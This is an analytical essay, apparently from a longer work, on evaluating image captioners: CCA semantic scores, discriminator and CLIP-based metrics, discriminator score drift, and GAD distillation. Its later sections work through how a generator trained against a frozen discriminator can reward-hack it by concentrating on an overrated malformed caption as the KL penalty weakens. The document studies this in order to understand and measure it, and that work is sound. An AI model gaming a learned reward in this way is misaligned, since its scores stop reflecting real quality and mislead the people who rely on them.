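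The two vectors can't be compared yet, because their numbers stand for different things. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a common space for them, using matched pairs of photographs and captions. It looks for one weighted sum of the caption's numbers and one weighted sum of the photograph's numbers that rise and fall together as closely as possible across the pairs. One such pair of sums might be high for sports captions and for sports photographs. CCA then finds a second pair of sums that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The matrix $U$ contains the weights for captions and $V$ those for photographs, while $\Sigma$ contains the strength of each correlation. The semantic score is the cosine of the angle between the two projected vectors:

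$$s(x,y) = \frac{\langle \Sigma U^\top x,\; V^\top y \rangle}{\lVert \Sigma U^\top x \rVert \, \lVert V^\top y \rVert}.$$

The cosine ranges from −1 to 1, and $\Sigma$ gives more weight to the strongly correlated sums. Suppose there are two sums, with correlations of 0.8 and 0.2, and a caption has the value 1 on both. After weighting, its vector is (0.8, 0.2). A photograph with values (1, 0) matches the caption only on the strongly correlated sum and scores 0.97, while one with values (0, 1) matches only on the weakly correlated sum and scores 0.24.

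Dognin and colleagues trained the retrieval model on about a million images from COCO and SBU, a collection of captioned photographs, to cover a wider range of scenes than COCO alone and reduce bias toward COCO's style. The model stays fixed while the captioner trains, so an unchanged caption always gets the same semantic score. But it is not fully independent of the captioners, which also learned from COCO.

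### What it does with the tennis photograph

Dognin and colleagues scored the five human captions of the tennis photograph, five captions of a refrigerator picture, and a series of altered captions and word lists. The table lists a selection from highest score to lowest.

| Caption | Type | Semantic score |
|---|---|---|
| the woman is playing tennis on the court | human, highest of five | 0.251 |
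| female tennis player reaches back to swing at the ball | human | 0.181 |
| female tennis fan reaches back to swing at the ball | wrong noun | 0.165 |
| male tennis player reaches back to swing at the ball | wrong sex | 0.153 |
| female tennis player looks back to swing at the ball | changed verb | 0.153 |
| a woman prepares to hit a tennis ball with a racket | human, lowest of five | 0.146 |
| female tennis player reaches back to swing at the boat | wrong noun | 0.124 |
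| tennis player ball | word list | 0.115 |
| a giraffe reaches back to swing at the ball | wrong subject | 0.054 |
| a store freezer is shown with food inside | from another picture | 0.006 |
| ball ball ball ball | repeated word | −0.002 |
| tennis | single word | −0.044 |

The score separates captions of this picture from captions of the other one. The five human captions score between 0.146 and 0.251, and the five refrigerator captions score between −0.029 and 0.011. Every altered version of "female tennis player reaches back to swing at the ball" also scores lower than the original.

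The score is much less reliable for comparing captions that are all about tennis. Two false captions, one with the "fan" and one with the "male" player, score higher than the true caption about hitting a ball with a racket. Changing "reaches back" to "looks back" lowers the score by about 0.028, as much as getting the player's sex wrong, although a player preparing to swing may well look back. The highest and lowest human captions differ by 0.105, nearly four times as much. So the wording of a single caption can easily affect its score more than a factual error does.

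Averaging over thousands of captions removes much of this variation, but only if it is random. If a captioner shifts during training toward phrases like "playing tennis on the court", its average score could rise without any gain in accuracy.

Grammar has some effect on the semantic score. "Tennis player ball" scores lower than any of the human captions, but its 0.115 is still almost two-thirds of the score for the full sentence about the player reaching back, and about twice the score for the fluent caption about a giraffe. Dognin and colleagues report that crude tricks such as repeating a word do not work, but caution that this doesn't prove the score can't be fooled. They tried a few dozen captions by hand on one photograph, far fewer than the millions a generator would produce if trained on the semantic score.

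### Seven captioners and their human ratings

To check the score against human judgment, Dognin and colleagues had five Amazon Mechanical Turk workers per image rate captions from 1 to 5. The captions came from seven ensembles, which each average the word probabilities of several trained models before choosing a word.

| Training of the ensemble | Semantic score | Mean human rating |
|---|---|---|
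| Discriminator, SCST, co-attention | 0.195 | 3.398 |
| Discriminator plus CIDEr, SCST, co-attention | 0.194 | 3.442 |
| Discriminator, SCST, joint embedding | 0.193 | 3.286 |
| Discriminator, soft Gumbel | 0.191 | 3.138 |
| Likelihood only | 0.189 | 3.222 |
| CIDEr reward | 0.186 | 3.297 |
| Discriminator, straight-through Gumbel with an added loss | 0.180 | 3.235 |

Dognin and colleagues plot these values with a regression line and conclude that the semantic score "correlates well" with human judgment. The Pearson correlation, which is 1 for points on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear trend, is 0.47. (This figure and those in the next paragraph are fresh calculations from the table, not results from the paper.)

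With seven ensembles, a correlation of 0.47 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.43 to 0.90, so the data are compatible with both a strong relationship and none. The correlation would have to exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level. It also depends heavily on individual ensembles, rising to 0.70 when the soft Gumbel ensemble is left out and falling to 0.34 when either of the top two is. The semantic score puts 14 of the 21 pairs of ensembles in the same order as the raters do.

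The two ensembles with the highest semantic scores also received the highest human ratings, which is encouraging but not enough to establish a good correlation. Even a perfect correlation across the averages of seven captioners would not show that the better of two captions for one photograph would get the higher score.

Dognin and colleagues also tested captions on photographs of objects in places where they don't belong. They extended an existing set to 269 such pictures, which they call the out-of-context set, and collected five human captions for each. Human captions had higher semantic scores than any model's captions on ordinary COCO pictures, but lower scores on the out-of-context pictures. The suggested explanation is that the words people need for strange scenes may differ from those in COCO and SBU, the datasets on which the retrieval model was trained.

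The published examples make it hard to believe that the semantic score is right to rank the human captions below the adversarially trained captioner's, although nobody rated the human captions on this set. For one picture, a person wrote "a white goat wearing a gold crown sits on a gold bed", and the captioner wrote "a painting of a vase in front of a fire hydrant". This example comes from a selection of deliberately bad ones, but it shows the kind of caption that would have to be better than a person's for the score to be right. If the explanation is correct, a captioner's semantic score could fall as it learned to describe unusual scenes as people do. Human ratings exist for only three ensembles on these pictures, and they add little evidence because two ensembles have the same semantic score, 0.122, and the third has only a slightly higher score, 0.127, and a slightly higher rating.

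### The discriminator as a judge

Dai and colleagues took the opposite approach and used their own co-trained discriminator as a metric, which they called E-GAN. On COCO, human captions averaged 0.626, captions from the adversarially trained generator 0.602, and captions from the likelihood-trained one 0.427. The order was the same on a second collection, Flickr30k, with averages of 0.464, 0.456 and 0.439.

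People agreed with this order. Thirty evaluators made about 3,000 choices between two captions of the same picture. They preferred the adversarially trained generator's captions to the likelihood-trained generator's 61% of the time. They preferred the adversarially trained generator's captions to human ones just over 24% of the time, and the likelihood-trained generator's to human ones 9% of the time. By contrast, the likelihood-trained generator ranked first on CIDEr in both collections.

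Dai and colleagues also calculated Kendall's rank correlation ($\tau$) between each metric and the human evaluation. Among pairs of items that people ranked differently, $\tau$ is roughly the share that the metric puts in the same order minus the share it puts in the opposite order, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what guessing would achieve. E-GAN had the highest $\tau$ of the three metrics, but at 0.14, its agreement with people was weak. CIDEr scored −0.30 and SPICE −0.25.

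Dognin and colleagues object that this comparison is unfair because only one generator had been trained to raise this discriminator's score. Part of its lead of 0.602 over 0.427 could therefore come from phrasing that suits this discriminator. Dai and colleagues added to the problem by using the discriminator to help select the test captions that it then scored. When generating those captions, they kept the partial captions with the highest expected discriminator score instead of the most probable ones.

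The scores may also be biased in the other direction. The discriminator was trained to give low scores to the adversarial generator's captions until the end of training, but to the likelihood-trained model's captions only at the start. Its scores for the two generators are therefore not directly comparable, and the net effect is hard to predict.

A second evaluator in the same study shows that scores depend heavily on the negative examples used in training. E-NGAN had the same design, but Dai and colleagues trained it only against captions from the likelihood-trained generator and did not update it as the adversarial generator learned. On COCO, it scored the adversarial captions at 0.528 and the human captions at 0.527. On Flickr30k, the scores were 0.582 for the adversarial captions and 0.482 for the human ones. People preferred the human captions by about three to one, so E-NGAN's ranking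 was wrong.

The agreement between E-GAN and the evaluators is still evidence that a discriminator can reflect human preferences, but it covers the ranking of only three kinds of caption. The user study establishes that the adversarial captions were better, and E-GAN's scores alone would have been weak evidence for this.

The objection does not apply to a discriminator that was not used to train any of the captioners. Berger and colleagues list two such metrics from 2018, LEIC and NNEval, which measure how likely a caption is to pass as human. UMIC, from 2021, was trained to distinguish human captions from synthetic bad ones, including captions that were ungrammatical or irrelevant or had a wrong keyword. Its $\tau$ with human ratings on the Composite benchmark was 0.56, compared with 0.38 for CIDEr, according to figures that Sarto and colleagues collected. Because some of the bad captions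 contain specific factual errors, UMIC's score should depend more on accuracy than the score of a discriminator trained only on human and generated captions.

### CLIPScore and later metrics

CLIPScore, which Jack Hessel and colleagues introduced in 2021, works like the semantic score but uses CLIP instead of CCA. Berger and colleagues put the two metrics in the same category. CLIP is a pair of neural networks trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet to give matching images and texts similar vectors. The score is the cosine between the image's vector and the text's vector, with negative values set to zero, multiplied by a constant.

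Later metrics build on this in several ways. PAC-S++ starts from CLIP and trains it further on cleaner captions. Polos, DENEB and Pearl learn to predict human ratings from the outputs of such networks. FLEUR prompts an image-capable language model to rate the caption, and *Rigel* (2026) trains such a model on human ratings. The table gives $\tau$ values from Sarto and colleagues' survey for two collections of human ratings, Flickr8k-Expert and Composite.

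| Metric | Uses the image | Flickr8k-Expert | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | no | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| METEOR | no | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| CIDEr | no | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| SPICE | no | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| CLIPScore | yes | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| PAC-S++ | yes | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Polos | yes | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| FLEUR | yes | 0.53 | 0.64 |

Every metric that uses the image agrees with people better than any metric that doesn't. *VCRScore* (2025) reports the same pattern with a different statistic. On about 18,000 image-caption pairs, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.22 for BLEU and 0.65 for CLIPScore. These results support the general design of the semantic score, though not the retrieval model that Dognin and colleagues used.

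But these correlations may not mean what they seem to. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, point out that the benchmarks contain many captions with the lowest possible rating, most of which plainly do not belong to the picture. A metric can earn a high $\tau$ just by spotting these. They show that $\tau$ is exactly the sum of two parts:

$$\tau = w_{\text{det}}\,(2\,\text{AUC} - 1) + w_{\text{rank}}\,\tau_A.$$

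The first part measures how well the metric detects the lowest-rated captions. AUC is the probability that the metric scores a randomly chosen acceptable caption above a randomly chosen lowest-rated one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, which makes this part zero. The second part measures how well the metric orders the acceptable captions, using $\tau_A$, the correlation for those captions alone. The two weights depend only on the distribution of ratings in the benchmark.

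On the Polaris test set, a recent benchmark in which 24% of the ratings are the lowest possible, detection accounts for about 70% of the best metric's $\tau$. Recent metrics hardly differ in detection there, since all have an AUC of about 0.96. When Zhang and colleagues removed the lowest-rated captions from three recent benchmarks, CLIPScore fell behind BLEU-1 on all of them, even though BLEU-1 only counts single words shared with the references. They suggest that the references help BLEU-1 register small differences, while CLIPScore has little information about the wording or completeness of a caption that already fits the picture.

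This matters for discriminator rewards because a captioner trained on likelihood seldom writes a caption unrelated to the picture. Further training mostly replaces one acceptable caption with another, and CLIPScore does worst on these comparisons. Zhang and colleagues did not test the semantic score, but it shows the same pattern in the tennis examples, where it separates out the refrigerator captions well but orders the tennis captions poorly. The mix of captions in each benchmark may also explain why CIDEr has a $\tau$ of 0.44 on Flickr8k-Expert, where 58% of the ratings are the lowest possible, but −0.30 in the study by Dai and colleagues, where most captions presumably fitted their pictures.

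People don't agree closely about acceptable captions either. On Polaris, the correlation between one person's rating and the average of the others was only 0.31 for captions above the lowest rating, so we can't expect a metric to reproduce every individual rating.

CLIP-based scores also tend to rise with caption length. *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues, 2024) reports that these scores are higher for long, detailed captions with bad grammar than for shorter correct ones, and that CLIP largely ignores word order. Captioners trained directly on such a score produce long and repetitive text. In the comparison by Sarto and colleagues, the average CLIPScore of the model InstructBLIP rose from 0.786 to 0.828 when its captions grew from 10 words to 43, while human captions averaged 0.782. The longer captions may well contain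 more correct information, so the increase is not necessarily an error. The human ratings offer little help in deciding this, and *BEiTScore* (2026) notes that the existing tests concentrate on short captions.

A published correlation can overstate how well a metric trained on human ratings would do on new captions, because the metric's training data may include test samples. Zhang and colleagues found 68% of the Polaris test samples in Pearl's training data, with the same ratings. When they retrained Pearl without any test samples, its $\tau$ on Polaris fell from 0.613 to 0.576. The size of the effect varies by metric. DENEB gained less than 0.01 from the test samples, though its training data contained half of them.

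With such duplicates excluded, the best metrics on Polaris were general-purpose models that can process images. They were given the photograph, the caption and the references and asked for a rating from 0 to 9, and they had not been trained on human caption ratings. Zhang and colleagues caution that such judges may favor text from similar models. *CapProbe* (2026) adds that their scores vary from run to run and that the references they use are often generated by GPT-style models. Even a judge that takes no part in training may share the captioner's tendencies if both derive from the same family of language models. *CapProbe* describes a method that depends less on a judge's preferences. A language model reads only the caption and answers multiple-choice questions about the picture, and the caption's score is the share of correct answers.

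## What happened to discriminator and semantic scores over training?

In the supplement to their captioning paper, Dognin and colleagues took one human caption for each of the 5,000 pictures in the COCO test set and tracked the discriminator's scores for these captions over 40 epochs of training. The pictures and captions stayed the same, so their semantic scores did too, and every change in the discriminator's scores came from the discriminator itself.

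### Human captions under a changing discriminator

The run used SCST and the joint-embedding discriminator, which had trained for 15 epochs before the captioner began to learn from it. Dognin and colleagues plotted each caption's semantic score against its discriminator score, so a point could move along one axis without moving along the other.

At the first epoch, the discriminator's scores covered a wide range, but most were close to 0 or 1. The points near 0 were human captions that the discriminator misclassified as negatives with high confidence. The points then quickly moved away from both extremes and clustered in the lower right corner of the plot, in a shape that Dognin and colleagues compare to a sail.

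"Lower right" probably means a fairly high discriminator score. The five human captions of the tennis picture average 0.19 on the semantic score, which would be near the bottom of a plot with that score on the vertical axis. The supplement does not quantify the drift, because it gives no average discriminator score for any epoch.

Dognin and colleagues report no correlation coefficient, although the experiment's heading mentions a correlation between the two scores. They color each point by its semantic score so readers can follow it across epochs. The coloring gives a rough impression of whether captions with high semantic scores moved differently from the rest, but it doesn't test for a difference.

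During training, SCST compares two captions of the same picture. The plot has only one caption per picture, so even a coefficient calculated from it would not have captured that comparison. Suppose the discriminator and the semantic score rate four captions as follows.

| Caption | Semantic score | Discriminator score |
|---|---|---|
| Picture A, human | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| Picture A, false | 0.15 | 0.3 |
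| Picture B, human | 0.15 | 0.7 |
| Picture B, false | 0.05 | 0.4 |

Within each picture, the human caption scores highest on both measures, so the discriminator would train the captioner in the right direction. But a plot of the two human captions alone would slope downward, because the one with the higher semantic score has the lower discriminator score. Scores could also slope upward across pictures even if the discriminator's ranking within each picture were useless. The plot therefore can't show whether the drift made the reward better or worse.

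The plot also comes from a single run with a single discriminator. Dognin and colleagues do not report the same test for their co-attention discriminator, which produced the captioners with the higher semantic scores. An earlier version of the paper, *Improved Image Captioning with Adversarial Semantic Alignment* (Melnyk, Sercu and colleagues, 2018), includes the same plot, so the two publications count as one experiment.

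No later study appears to have repeated the measurement. Ma and colleagues track their discriminator's accuracy during training, but on newly generated responses, which change with every update. If accuracy falls, the generator may have improved or the discriminator may have got worse. They also compared two discriminators on fixed text, but only after training had ended.

### Why the scores might have left the extremes

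Dognin and colleagues describe the movement as the discriminator learning to distinguish real captions from fake ones. This would explain why points moved away from 0, but it is an odd explanation for points moving away from 1. If the captioner had stayed the same and the discriminator had only become better at recognizing human captions, all the points should have moved towards 1.

The captioner was changing, however. By the formula for the optimal score, as the captioner approaches the human distribution, the scores of captions that people rarely write for other pictures should move from both ends towards 2/3. The scores in the plot move in that direction, but this explanation is an inference from the formula. Dognin and colleagues do not compare their scores with 2/3, and a cluster "away from the edges" could just as well be centered at 0.5 or 0.8.

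The starting scores fit the formula less well. An optimal discriminator gives a caption 0.05 or less only if the caption is at least 19 times as common among the negatives as among the human captions of that picture. Such captions can't exceed 100% of the negatives, so they make up at most 1/19, or about 5%, of the human captions. If many more than 250 of the 5,000 captions started near 0, the discriminator was far from its optimum when the run began, and part of the later movement in scores came from correcting that error. The supplement does not report how many captions started near 0.

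Overconfidence is a likely cause of such an error. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match the real frequencies, so that 80% of the captions it scores at 0.8 are human (with the negatives weighted as in the loss). A discriminator trained for fifteen epochs on the same human captions could easily become overconfident. The captioner's output keeps changing during adversarial training, so an overconfident discriminator can make confident mistakes on the new captions, which the loss penalizes heavily.

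A correction like this can change every score without reordering the captions. For example, if four captions have odds of 81, 16, 1/16 and 1/81, and the discriminator shrinks the logarithm of each to a quarter of its value, the odds become 3, 2, 1/2 and 1/3.

| Odds before | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| 81 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| 1/16 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| 1/81 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

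These scores move from both extremes toward the middle, much as in the experiment, even if the generator has not improved. When a sampled caption has the top score and the greedy caption has the bottom one, the SCST advantage falls from 4.39 to 1.10. When the two captions have the top two scores, it rises from 0.05 to 0.12. The captioner would therefore learn less from large differences between captions and more from differences between good ones.

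Alternatively, the discriminator may have failed to keep up with the generator. If it could not tell any captions apart, it would minimize the captioning loss by scoring every caption 0.5. Its scores for human captions would then also move away from the extremes, and without numbers, a cluster around 0.5 is hard to distinguish from one around 2/3. Scores for mismatched captions would separate the two cases, because they should stay near 0 if the discriminator still works and rise towards 0.5 if it does not, but the plot includes only correctly matched human captions.

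Overfitting is harder to judge. In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2020), the discriminator's scores for real and generated images overlap at first, then drift apart as it becomes more confident. Image quality starts to decline at about the point where the overlap becomes too small, which happens earlier with less training data. Scores that move inward do not look like this kind of growing overconfidence.

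But the captions in the experiment came from test pictures, which the discriminator had not trained on, and overfitting affects scores on unseen data differently. In the same study, accuracy on a separate validation set fell. *Ensembling Off-the-shelf Models for GAN Training* (2021) also tracks accuracy on held-out real images. It trains on 1,000 face photographs and finds that a standard discriminator overfits even with a technique designed to prevent it. A discriminator that memorizes its training captions could keep scoring them near 1 while its scores for unseen human captions fall. To rule this out, Dognin and colleagues would have had to plot scores for human captions from the training pictures as well. Their training set is far larger, with about 113,000 pictures and five captions each, so severe memorization is less likely but still possible.

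More data does not guarantee an optimal score either. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) trained a discriminator on a dataset large enough to characterize both distributions, and its scores still differed greatly from the theoretical optimum. The paper attributes this to good generated samples still being labeled as negatives. As the generator improves, its output looks more like mislabeled real examples, and the discriminator overfits to them. This is a good reason not to treat 2/3 as a value that a real discriminator should reach.

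I would not choose between these explanations from one scatter plot. A better captioner and a correction of early overconfidence are both plausible, and they may well have happened together. The experiment does establish that the scores drifted, since the same discriminator scored thousands of unchanged human captions differently at different stages of training.

### Semantic scores of the generated captions

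To find out whether the captioners improved, Dognin and colleagues used a fixed scorer to score the captions that each captioner wrote for the COCO test pictures. The table shows the results for captioners with attention, which lets them focus on different parts of the picture as they write. Each number is an average over four training runs with different random seeds. Vocabulary is the share of the 10,096 available words that a captioner used.

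| Training | Semantic score | CIDEr | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 0.186 | 101.6 | 9.2% |
| CIDEr reward | 0.184 | 116.1 | 5.1% |
| Discriminator, SCST, co-attention | 0.190 | 97.5 | 11.0% |
| Discriminator plus CIDEr, SCST, co-attention | 0.192 | 111.1 | 7.3% |
| Discriminator, SCST, joint embedding | 0.188 | 97.1 | 11.2% |
| Discriminator plus CIDEr, SCST, joint embedding | 0.190 | 108.2 | 8.3% |
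| Discriminator, soft Gumbel | 0.187 | 93.6 | 11.1% |
| Discriminator, straight-through Gumbel | 0.184 | 95.4 | 10.1% |
| Discriminator, straight-through Gumbel with an added loss | 0.175 | 92.1 | 8.6% |

The four SCST captioners with a discriminator have the highest semantic scores. Over the 40 epochs that Dognin and colleagues tracked, these scores rose steadily and passed those of the likelihood and CIDEr captioners about midway through. The captioners with the co-attention discriminator stayed ahead of those with the joint-embedding one.

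The gain from 0.186 to 0.190 is small, but it is larger than the variation between seeds, which had a standard deviation of 0.001 or less in both cases. Changing "female" to "male" in a caption of the tennis picture lowers the semantic score by 0.028, so the average would rise by 0.004 if one caption in seven improved by that amount and the others stayed the same.

CIDEr, by contrast, fell from 101.6 to 97.5. Dognin and colleagues expected this, since more descriptive captions tend to score lower on CIDEr. The vocabulary results support their explanation, as the discriminator reward raised the number of different words from about 930 to 1,110. The semantic score did not fall, as it should have if the captions had lost CIDEr by making more mistakes.

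Dognin and colleagues report that semantic scores and vocabulary rose together during training. This is weak evidence of a connection, because any two quantities that rise over 40 epochs will correlate. The final results show that a captioner can have one without the other. The captioner with the highest semantic score, 0.192, has a smaller vocabulary than likelihood training produced, and the one with the largest vocabulary scores only 0.188.

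The semantic score can miss some errors because the captioners, the discriminators and the retrieval model behind the score all process images with the same type of image-recognition network, ResNet-101. If that network confuses two objects, the captioner can name the wrong one, and neither the reward nor the semantic score is likely to reflect the error.

### Adding CIDEr to the reward

Mixing CIDEr into the discriminator reward gave the best semantic score in the table. This is a little surprising, since CIDEr alone gave the lowest score of any SCST captioner. On COCO, adding CIDEr raised the semantic score by 0.002 with either discriminator, and it recovered the lost CIDEr score but reduced vocabulary. Dognin and colleagues judged the co-attention version of the mixed-reward captioner the best overall.

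The benefit is less convincing in the rest of their results. They also trained captioners without attention, and tested all the captioners on the out-of-context pictures too. The next table gives the semantic scores.

| Captioner and test pictures | Likelihood | CIDEr | Co-attention | Co-attention plus CIDEr | Joint embedding | Joint embedding plus CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, COCO | 0.186 | 0.184 | 0.190 | 0.192 | 0.188 | 0.190 |
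| Attention, out-of-context | 0.118 | 0.117 | 0.124 | 0.122 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| No attention, COCO | 0.175 | 0.173 | 0.184 | 0.183 | 0.181 | 0.182 |
| No attention, out-of-context | 0.103 | 0.101 | 0.111 | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.106 |

The discriminator reward alone gives a higher semantic score than likelihood training in all eight comparisons. The gain is largest for the captioners without attention on COCO, at 0.009 with the co-attention discriminator. The effect of adding CIDEr depends on the captioner and the pictures. It raises the semantic score in three comparisons, lowers it in four and makes no difference in one, and most of these changes are about as small as the variation between seeds. The eight comparisons are not independent, because each captioner appears twice. The semantic score is also less trustworthy on the out-of-context pictures, where it ranks human captions below generated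 ones.

The gain on COCO may come partly from faster learning. The captioners with the mixed reward started below both baselines and then improved faster than those with the discriminator alone. Dognin and colleagues found that the pure discriminator reward produced the smallest gradients of all the methods they compared. CIDEr has a weight of five and contributes a great deal to the mixed reward. On the scale where likelihood training's CIDEr score of 101.6 is 1.016, a sampled caption that beats the greedy one by 10 CIDEr points gains 0.5 in advantage, while a discriminator score of 0.6 against 0.4 adds only 0.2. Larger updates can take a captioner further in 40 epochs, and the slower one might have caught up with more training, but the paper doesn't test this.

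### Did quality fall while the scores drifted?

The fixed-caption experiment used a joint-embedding discriminator. Captioners trained with this type of discriminator reached a semantic score of 0.188, or 0.190 with CIDEr in the reward, compared with 0.186 for likelihood training. By that score, the captions became slightly better while the discriminator's scores for a fixed set of human captions drifted. The study does not show that semantic quality fell.

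It does not test for reward hacking, however. That would require tracking both the discriminator's score and the semantic score of the generated captions during training, and looking for a period when the first rises while the second stalls or drops. Of these two curves, Dognin and colleagues publish only the semantic one for the SCST captioners and only the discriminator one for the Gumbel captioners.

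### Discriminator averages in the Gumbel runs

During the three Gumbel runs, Dognin and colleagues recorded the discriminator's average score for each batch. Human captions averaged roughly 0.75, generated captions 0.5, and human captions written for other pictures 0.1. They took this as a sign of healthy training because the discriminator could still tell the three groups apart.

The averages do fit together well. For an optimal discriminator, let $n(w)$ be the probability of caption $w$ among all the negatives. Then

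$$\sum_w n(w)\,D^*(w) = \sum_w \frac{n(w)\,p(w)}{p(w)+n(w)} = \sum_w p(w)\,\big(1 - D^*(w)\big),$$

so the average score of the negatives should equal one minus the average score of the human captions. Generated and mismatched captions each carry half the weight, which gives the negatives an average of 0.30, close to the expected 0.25. The discriminators were thus about as confident, on average, as they should have been.

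The averages also show that the captioners had not matched human captions. With a perfect generator, human and generated captions would both score close to 0.67, but here they are 0.25 apart. Melnyk and colleagues write that the two models reach an equilibrium at the end of training, though this gap suggests that they did not.

An average doesn't show whether the scores cluster, though. Human captions would average 0.75 if each scored 0.75, but also if three quarters scored 1 and the rest scored 0. The second case is closer to how the joint-embedding discriminator started in the fixed-caption experiment. The Gumbel runs also used the co-attention discriminator, and their averages come from training batches, so these averages can't supply the numbers missing from the scatter plot.

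Healthy-looking average discriminator scores did not guarantee good captions or stable training. Dognin and colleagues often saw instability in Gumbel training after 15 epochs. The third Gumbel method adds a feature-matching loss, which pushes the discriminator's internal representations of a generated caption and its picture towards its representations of the human caption and the same picture. This method ended with a semantic score of 0.175, well below the 0.186 of likelihood training, while soft Gumbel reached 0.187. Yet the supplement gives the same rough average discriminator scores for all three Gumbel methods, so these averages did not indicate which captioner would do worst.

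## How does a generator exploit a discriminator that is no longer updated?

Freezing the discriminator stops score drift. A caption that scores 0.6 at the start of the generator's training still scores 0.6 at the end, so a rise in the average score means the generator is writing different captions, though not necessarily better ones. The discriminator no longer learns from what the generator writes, so a trick that raises the score keeps working however often the generator repeats it.

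### Maximizing a fixed score

The generator's average reward is still $\sum_w g(w)\, r(w)$, but the reward $r$ is now fixed. This average is highest only when the generator puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or splits it among texts that tie for the highest score. A generator that maximizes only reward therefore ends up with a single text for each prompt, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*.

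They distinguish this collapse from reward hacking, in which the highest-scoring text is bad. Even with a perfect reward, the generator would collapse, writing the best caption for the tennis photograph every time.

The text that a learned discriminator scores highest is likely to be one it has overrated. A vocabulary of ten thousand words allows $10^{64}$ different strings of 16 words, while COCO's training set contains about 565,000 human captions. The discriminator can score all of these strings, but its training only constrains the scores of texts that resemble its examples. If it mistakenly scores even a few of the others above the best human caption, the highest-scoring string is one of them.

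A policy gradient learns only from texts that the generator samples, so the generator can't jump straight to the text that the discriminator scores highest. Suppose a malformed caption has a probability of 1% and the generator writes a group of eight captions per photograph under GRPO. The malformed caption appears in about 8% of the groups. If it appears once and the other seven captions tie below it, its advantage is √7, or about 2.65, however small its lead. The update makes the caption more likely, so it appears in more groups and is reinforced more often. A caption with a probability of one in a billion practically never appears. The generator can reach such a caption only through intermediate captions that each score a little higher than the last.

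### The penalty for leaving the reference model

The usual safeguard is a penalty for departing from a reference model $g_0$, typically the generator as it was before reward training. The generator then maximizes

$$\sum_w g(w)\, r(w) \;-\; \beta \sum_w g(w) \log \frac{g(w)}{g_0(w)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model. It is zero when the generator has not changed, and $\beta$ sets how much reward a given departure costs. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one text to another must bring no gain, so the derivative $r(w) - \beta \log\frac{g(w)}{g_0(w)} - \beta$ has the same value for every text. Solving for $g$ gives

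$$g^*(w) = \frac{1}{Z}\, g_0(w)\, e^{r(w)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. This extends the earlier rule of multiplying the starting distribution by $e^{r}$ to a penalty of any strength.

Suppose the reference model writes only three captions for the tennis photograph. "A woman playing tennis on a court" has a probability of 0.70 and a reward of 0.6. "A woman swinging a racket at a ball" has a probability of 0.29 and a reward of 0.5. The third, "woman tennis racket court court", has a probability of 0.01, but the frozen discriminator was never trained on anything like it and gives it a reward of 0.95.

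| $\beta$ | "playing tennis" | "swinging a racket" | Malformed caption | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 75% | 19% | 6% | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 62% | 9% | 29% | 0.69 |
| 0.05 | 6% | 0.3% | 94% | 0.93 |

The average reward rises from row to row, so someone who watched only the reward would see steady improvement. The penalty works fairly well at $\beta = 0.2$, but at 0.05 the generator writes almost nothing but the malformed caption. The change is abrupt because the effect of the score difference is exponential in $1/\beta$. The malformed caption scores 0.35 higher than the first caption, which multiplies its relative probability by $e^{0.35/\beta}$, or 33 at $\beta = 0.1$ and about 1,100 at $\beta = 0.05$. It starts out 70 times less probable than the first caption, so it becomes the more probable of the two once $\beta$ falls below about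 0.08. Calculating this threshold requires knowing how far the worst mistake outscores good text, and nobody knows that in advance with a real discriminator.

A frozen discriminator can mislead the generator even if it makes no mistakes, because its score still reflects the density ratio between the teacher and an earlier version of the generator. In the example from Ma and colleagues, the teacher gives response A 80% of the time and the generator starts at 20%. With that initial generator as the reference model, the formula gives 80% at $\beta = 1$, 98.5% at $\beta = 0.5$, and 100% without a penalty. A co-trained discriminator would score A and B equally once the generator reached 80%, and would score B higher if it went past that.

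### Generative Adversarial Distillation

The best-known test of a frozen discriminator on a large language model comes from Chi and colleagues, who call their method Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD). In distillation, the generator is called the student. The teacher here is GPT-5-Chat, whose text is available but whose word probabilities are not. The students were Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and Llama models with 3 and 8 billion.

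The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra output layer, which turns the model's internal state at the last token into a score $D$. For a teacher response $y_T$ and a student response $y_S$ to the same prompt, its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(D(y_T) - D(y_S)\big),$$

the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability that $y_T$ is the teacher's response. The discriminator compares each of the student's eight responses per prompt with the same teacher response. Chi and colleagues used about 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and trained for about 2,400 steps, including the warm-up. The weight of the KL penalty was only 0.001.

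For comparison, they trained the same students on the teacher's text by likelihood alone. GPT-4o wrote a reference answer to each of 500 test prompts and graded the students' responses against it. The table also gives the average response length in tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Student | Score before training | Likelihood training | GAD | Length before training | Length with GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
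| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 339 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 345 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 322 | 439 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 334 | 372 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 329 | 395 |

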